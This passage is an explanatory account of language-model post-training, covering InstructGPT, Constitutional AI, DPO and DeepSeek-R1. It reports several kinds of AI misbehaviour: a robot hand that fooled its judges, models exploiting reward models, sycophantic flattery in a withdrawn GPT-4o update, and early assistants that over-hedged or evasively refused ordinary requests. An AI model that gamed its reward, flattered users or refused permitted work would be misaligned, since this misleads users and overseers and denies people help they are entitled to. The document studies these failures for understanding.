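Their method also cannot detect mistakes by the human judges, because it treats a reward model's scores as the truth. Christiano's team had seen such a mistake when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and this fooled the human judges.

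### How many comparisons a given amount of optimisation needs

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

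√(min(ln M, K))

The reasoning treats the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of 2M draws exceeds the average by at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations, which limits the gain. A separate argument based on the divergence gives a limit of √(2K), and the lower limit applies.

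Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the first ceiling by only about 11 per cent in the simplest version of the theory. It also allows only about 2.3 nats of additional divergence, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, and the rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain. The rule describes a gain that levels off, so it doesn't predict how steeply quality falls if a developer continues past that point. Aouad and colleagues also cite studies in which averaging several reward models, or lowering the reward where it is uncertain, reduced this decline.

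## 2022: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the three-stage pipeline

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries, first on demonstrations and then on comparisons. OpenAI then extended the method to instructions of every kind to produce InstructGPT, a series of models based on GPT-3 that became the default for its customers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training stages, which OpenAI used again for ChatGPT later that year.

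### One prompt through the pipeline

One prompt in OpenAI's dataset asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The base model, GPT-3, ignores the request and adds the next step of the recipe, which is to bake the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. Three further steps turn this model into InstructGPT:

1. **Demonstration.** A labeller writes the desired answer, here a plain list of nine ingredients. Supervised fine-tuning then trains GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples for 16 epochs. The loss on unseen demonstrations was lowest after one epoch, but further epochs still improved people's ratings of the answers.
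2. **Ranking.** The fine-tuned model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Four answers give 6 pairs to compare, and nine give 36. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learns from these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model with 175 billion parameters would have cost far more to use, and its training was unstable.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the parameters. OpenAI did this 256,000 times with about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt.

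In the last step, the researchers also mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data. The model learns to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

The first part is the reward for answer y to prompt x, minus the KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model ρ. The second part is the next-token objective again, applied to a piece of pre-training text z. The constant γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, is the weight of this second part.

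The finished model did produce a shopping list, though it first completed the recipe, as GPT-3 had. It also invented quantities, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

Customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to write the first prompts. In early 2021, OpenAI released a model trained on the labellers' demonstrations, and most later prompts came from customers who tried it on a test page. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each organisation and removed personal information from the training set.

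### Data and compute at each stage

| Stage | Training data | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of pre-training compute (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 300 billion tokens | 3,640 | 100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 prompts with demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13 |
| Reward model | 33,207 prompts with ranked answers | not published, at most about 0.3 | under 0.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts without human labels | 60 | 1.6 |

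The compute figures are for the 175-billion-parameter model, except the reward model's, which is for a smaller model. The upper limit for the reward model comes from the 6ND rule, assuming that every prompt had nine answers and each filled the 2,048-token context.

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The demonstrations in the training set therefore came to about 550,000 tokens, or one token for every 540,000 tokens of pre-training. The rankings provided between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

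Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days were probably used on pre-training text. OpenAI used about two million pieces of this text, eight times the number of answers. If each piece was 2,048 tokens long, the 6ND rule gives about 51 petaflop/s-days. That would leave about 9 for learning from the reward model, well under 1 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

These figures exclude the labellers' time and the experiments that preceded the final run. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

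### Who judged the answers, and what they preferred

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who agreed with its researchers on rankings and on which texts were offensive, and who wrote good answers to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 per cent each) and American (17 per cent). The contractors agreed with each other on 73 per cent of comparisons.

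In the main test, labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although it needs less than a hundredth of the compute per token.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. Some of that gap arose because GPT-3 was poor at inferring what users wanted, so the researchers also tested it with worked examples in its prompt. Two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best examples, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. The supervised model ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so demonstrations and reinforcement learning each contributed to the improvement.

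The test could have favoured InstructGPT because the prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model and the judges had also produced the training data. Neither seems to explain the result, since the models ranked much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and a separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original judges did. But both groups came from the same two companies, so their judgements are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

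### Truthfulness and toxicity

Some tasks, such as summarising, require an answer based only on the text in the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of its answers to these tasks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

The gain on TruthfulQA was less clear. This benchmark has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that people may answer with a popular falsehood. An automatic judge rated 25 per cent of GPT-3's answers and 69 per cent of InstructGPT's as both true and informative. Human ratings showed a much smaller gain, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but they changed this to "more often" in the published version.

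To measure toxicity, OpenAI had the models continue 5,000 sentence openings and scored the results with an automatic tool. A higher score means more toxic text:

| Instruction given first | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful, and it was considerably more toxic when told to be offensive. It was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, told Fortune (2022) that this created a potential for abuse. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

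The model also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed possible factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this by telling labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

### Losses on public benchmarks

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some standard tests. OpenAI calls such a loss an alignment tax, because it gives developers a reason to avoid the training. The table shows scores without examples in the prompt, for models with 175 billion parameters:

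| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning alone | With pre-training text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with simple arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

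Mixing in pre-training text recovered most of the lost performance on every benchmark except DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so InstructGPT had kept most of the skill but did not show it without examples.

A simpler possible remedy was to strengthen the KL penalty. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising it to 100 times its normal strength did not restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward.

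### Comparison with instruction tuning on public datasets

Other researchers had taught models to follow instructions without collecting new human answers. They used instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many existing datasets after rewriting each example as an instruction with a correct response. FLAN and T0, two such collections from 2021, cover tasks such as translation, classification and question answering.

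OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from the FLAN dataset and another on roughly a million from T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 per cent of the time. Both models also did worse than a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 13,000 demonstrations, although they were trained on about 80 times as many examples.

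The researchers' main explanation is that the public datasets consist of tasks that are easy to score automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The result therefore shows the value of training on the kind of request a model will receive. A test of translation and classification could have favoured FLAN or T0.

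### Anthropic's assistant and ChatGPT

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, was also training assistants with RLHF. OpenAI asked its labellers for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, criteria close to those in a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. In a 2022 study that Ouyang and colleagues cite as concurrent work, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They did this because the two often conflict, for example when a model avoids harm by refusing every request and so fails to help the user.

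OpenAI dealt with the conflict differently, telling labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. As a result, InstructGPT followed most harmful requests, and OpenAI left teaching it to refuse for later work.

OpenAI (2022) described its training method when it launched ChatGPT but gave no dataset sizes or compute figures. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. The main change from InstructGPT was the use of conversations. Trainers wrote both sides of a dialogue, with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI added these dialogues to the InstructGPT data. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers talk to the chatbot. It then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI repeated the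 ranking and the reinforcement learning several times.

OpenAI also explained why ChatGPT sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence. Nothing in reinforcement learning checked whether an answer was true, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations were also flawed because they reflected what their human authors knew, while the best answer depends on what the model knows. A model trained to copy answers it has no basis for may learn to guess. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

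### Do the later stages add ability or bring it out?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that a stage using less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pre-training cannot teach the model much that is new.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made this into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers totalling about 750,000 tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the examples themselves and took most of the others from question-and-answer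 sites and how-to articles.

People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts:

| Other assistant | LIMA's answer equal or better (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46 |
| Bard (Google) | 58 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65 |

LIMA also beat a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. In experiments with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but more examples of the same kind did not.

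LIMA shows that 1,000 examples can produce a good assistant, but it does not show that RLHF is unnecessary. The commercial assistants in the table started from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of later training. OpenAI had trained the same base model with and without reinforcement learning, and its labellers preferred the version with it. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of how to handle dangerous requests, but the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

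Human preference may also be a poor measure of ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on exam questions and tests of factual knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but adding more of ChatGPT's output did not.

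This supports the view that knowledge comes from pre-training, but it weakens LIMA's evidence, which rests mainly on people's preferences. Gudibande and colleagues also found an exception, in which training on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark, Natural Questions, brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. These examples were too few to contain most of the facts tested, so the model probably learned to recall and state facts from pre-training.

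Mathematics is a harder test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a copy of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with copies fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task. The specialised copies did far better on school mathematics and multi-step questions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that giving base models only the superficial part of what alignment training teaches made them safe and non-toxic, but they still lagged behind fully trained models on mathematics and TruthfulQA. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that ordinary alignment mostly changes a narrow set of stylistic words, but that the abilities of models trained to reason may be less superficial.

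These results do not settle the question, because a thousand mathematics problems might teach a model a method or help it use one it had already learned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It proposes measuring how long a program has to be to get a given performance out of a model. A short program means the ability is easy to reach. In tests on two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, post-training made the same strong performance possible with much shorter programs.

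On this measure, pre-training makes good performance possible and later training makes it easier to reach. This account fits the evidence on style, safety and factual recall well. It is more debatable for mathematics, because an ability that takes a long program to reach is of little use to an ordinary user. All these studies cover fairly small amounts of later training, so they cannot show what much longer reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would add.

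### Whose preferences the model learns

Critics of RLHF often say that it trains a model to satisfy a small, unrepresentative group. Ouyang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. InstructGPT's behaviour depended on some 40 labellers, on the OpenAI researchers who wrote their instructions and answered their questions, and on the customers who supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI selected customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards OpenAI's networks. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English.

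Labellers could not see why a customer had written a prompt, and what customers want may differ from what is good for their users. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its website for as long as possible. Usually only one labeller judged each comparison, so the data seldom recorded disagreement. Even with more labellers per comparison, following their average preference can be wrong, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

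OpenAI replied that it had shown only that a model can learn the preferences of a particular group, and that it did not claim to have chosen the right group. It also argued that no single model can satisfy everyone, and suggested models that users could adapt to the values of different groups. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include and what limits to set.

### Flattery of the user

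A model trained on people's approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants, and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones. In those cases, optimising more strongly against the reward model can make the assistant less truthful.

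In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

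OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each harmless alone, had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The tests before release did not stop it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Such a trial is a weak safeguard against flattery, because it relies on the same kind of approval the model has learned to win.

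Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the company's own. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI admitted it had been wrong to give the trial's results more weight than its testers' doubts. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

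## 2022 to 2026: how the stages after pre-training changed

InstructGPT's training relied on people to write demonstrations and then to rank answers. Over the next four years, developers began using language models and automatic checks for much of this work, and found a way to train models on comparisons between answers without reinforcement learning. They also used far more compute for the stages after pre-training.

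### AI judgements in place of human labels

Anthropic's early assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, because its labellers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline such requests and explain why. They used no human labels for harmfulness. Instead they wrote a "constitution" of short principles, one of which asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The method has two stages:

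1. **Revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times in all. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
2. **Comparison.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and gives each a probability of being the better one. A reward model learns from these probabilities, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

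In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, the critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advises against hacking.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43 per cent of the labels. Crowd workers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant less harmful and only slightly less helpful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The test favoured the new method because the workers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, and the other model had learned to be evasive from older labels.

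Some parts of the procedure mattered less than expected. Large models did about as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first, and adding more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. Too much training against the reward model could also make the assistant worse, as with human labels. Overtrained assistants became harsh, or told users asking about racism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

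The main practical gain is that a developer can change the assistant's aims by editing a page of principles instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. But the assistant's behavior then depends heavily on which principles the developer chooses, and Bai and colleagues admitted choosing theirs ad hoc.

### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

RLHF trains a reward model and then generates fresh text throughout reinforcement learning, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both steps and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, rests on the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty. With its scaling factor Z(x) written out, the formula is

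π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, ρ is the starting model, r is the reward for output y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two outputs. Both answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for each and cancels out. If y₁ is the preferred output and y₂ the rejected one, the loss for a comparison becomes

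loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x)] − β × ln[π(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Before training, π and ρ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred output 20 times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. The difference in reward is then 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, and the loss falls to 0.53. Ordinary gradient steps are enough to lower it, as in supervised fine-tuning.

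Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. GPT-4, as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. These results make DPO a credible replacement for PPO in models of up to 6 billion parameters, the largest the researchers tried. Their dialogue experiment is weaker evidence, because the only PPO model they had for comparison did no better than its base model.

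DPO removes the separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurred in later experiments with methods of this kind. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so any mistakes the labellers made stay in the training signal.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a judge, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running tests on code. These verifiable rewards are easy to compute and hard for the model to exploit, so developers can train against them for much longer than against a reward model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this approach prominent. It writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about its training.

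The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. In their first experiment, R1-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning to it without any supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human demonstrations would hold the model back, since people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that lead to a solution.

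R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because programs could not easily check them, and they avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because R1-Zero might learn to exploit them.

PPO's value network is usually about as large as the model itself, and predicting the reward partway through an answer is especially difficult for long reasoning, in which the model may later abandon what it has written. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares complete answers instead. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

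Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. Suppose that 4 are correct, with a reward of 1, and 12 are wrong, with a reward of 0 (ignoring the format reward). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages change with the difficulty of the question:

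| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore produces a strong correction. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty, but the penalty constrains the model less. DeepSeek gave it a small weight and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from the base model if that raised its rewards. In a test on a smaller model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was mostly that it needed less computation and tuning.

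### What R1-Zero and R1 achieved

R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

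The model developed this growing habit of self-correction without demonstrations during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek presented it as the model's own discovery. But the base model had already been trained on many worked solutions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its web text included answers written by OpenAI's models. The sharp rise in "wait" after step 8,000 also roughly coincided with DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

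R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated between the two kinds of training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable reasoning examples. DeepSeek made these by tidying up correct answers from R1-Zero.
2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
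3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly correct answers that the model had generated, and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

After the first stage, the model was better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 59.0 per cent, well below R1-Zero's. The second stage raised it to 74.0. The fourth barely changed the mathematics scores but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, from 62.1 to 87.6. The table compares the results with those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model, and with OpenAI's published figures for o1.

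| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (per cent) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science, per cent) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, per cent) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions, per cent) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | – |
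| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | – |

The gains were largest where a program could check the answer quickly. Software repair improved less, which DeepSeek attributed to slow tests that had limited reinforcement learning on such tasks. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the mathematics results, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on a 2024 Chinese competition held after the base model's training data was collected.

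Reward models remained the weak point. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training let the model exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The comparisons behind that reward came mostly from DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. It judged 66,000 pairs of answers, each four times in random order to reduce any bias towards the first or second position. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains the order of the stages similarly, saying that preference rewards become safe to add only once the model's reasoning is well established.

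Supervised fine-tuning had also grown. R1 used 804,745 examples, about 60 times as many as InstructGPT. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 per cent of the compute for pre-training. The share for InstructGPT was 1.6 per cent. R1-Zero's figure compares chip-hours, and chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text, so its share of FLOP was probably lower.

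Khatri and colleagues also cite announcements by OpenAI and xAI that imply a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The announcements don't give reinforcement learning's share of total compute, but growth this fast cannot last. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75 per cent, one tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 38 per cent of pre-training compute, and a second would bring it to almost four times pre-training compute. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total training compute.

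How much a developer gains from the extra compute was unclear, because reinforcement learning had no equivalent of the scaling laws for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems they had held back. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

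R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. B was about 2 in the best recipe. With B at 2, a run has made 20 per cent of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 80 per cent at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid. After that, more compute raises the pass rate very little unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

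Several choices did raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so pre-training and reinforcement learning are complements more than substitutes.

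Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000. This is strong evidence for a stable recipe on one type of problem, but weaker evidence about other skills, because the held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines the related question of how best to use the compute that goes into generating answers.

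### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Reasoning models revived the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis in a new form. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training on verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but does not enable it to reach new ones.

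Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A made-up case with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Success rate per attempt, problem 1 | Success rate per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
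|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 6 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| After reinforcement learning | 90 per cent | 0 per cent | 45 per cent | 50 per cent |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

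Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, gave the same result. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers let smaller models solve problems they could not solve before.

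DeepSeek's explanation of R1 is compatible with this. Guo and colleagues write that pre-training on mathematics and code lets the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen. GRPO's formula is also consistent with it, because a problem the model never solves provides no advantage to learn from.

The replies argue that longer or better-organised training can achieve more. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 study that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also contradicts Yue and colleagues, and credits a curriculum, a planned selection or order of training problems. A curriculum could plausibly help because practice on easier problems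 may let the model occasionally solve harder ones, and GRPO can learn from a single success in 16 attempts.

Yue and colleagues make a good case about the training runs they studied, but most of those runs were small compared with R1's, and they expected that more training and interaction with an environment might change the result. Their measure is also a generous standard for what a base model "can" do. A correct answer that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Training that makes that answer appear on the first attempt is a large gain for ordinary users, even if it adds nothing to what the model could in principle produce.

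### The stages in 2026

By 2026, developers commonly put another stage between pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, called mid-training, the model continues to predict the next token, but on a smaller, selected mixture that may emphasise mathematics, code or long documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* includes it in an exercise on building a chatbot, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines it alongside the stages before and after. A typical sequence is now:

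| Stage | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | The next token in a very large collection of text |
| Mid-training | The next token in a smaller, selected collection |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, many of them written by other models |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Known answers, unit tests or the final state of a tool-using task |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO on preferences | Comparisons by people or models |

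The last two stages can overlap or alternate, as they did for R1.

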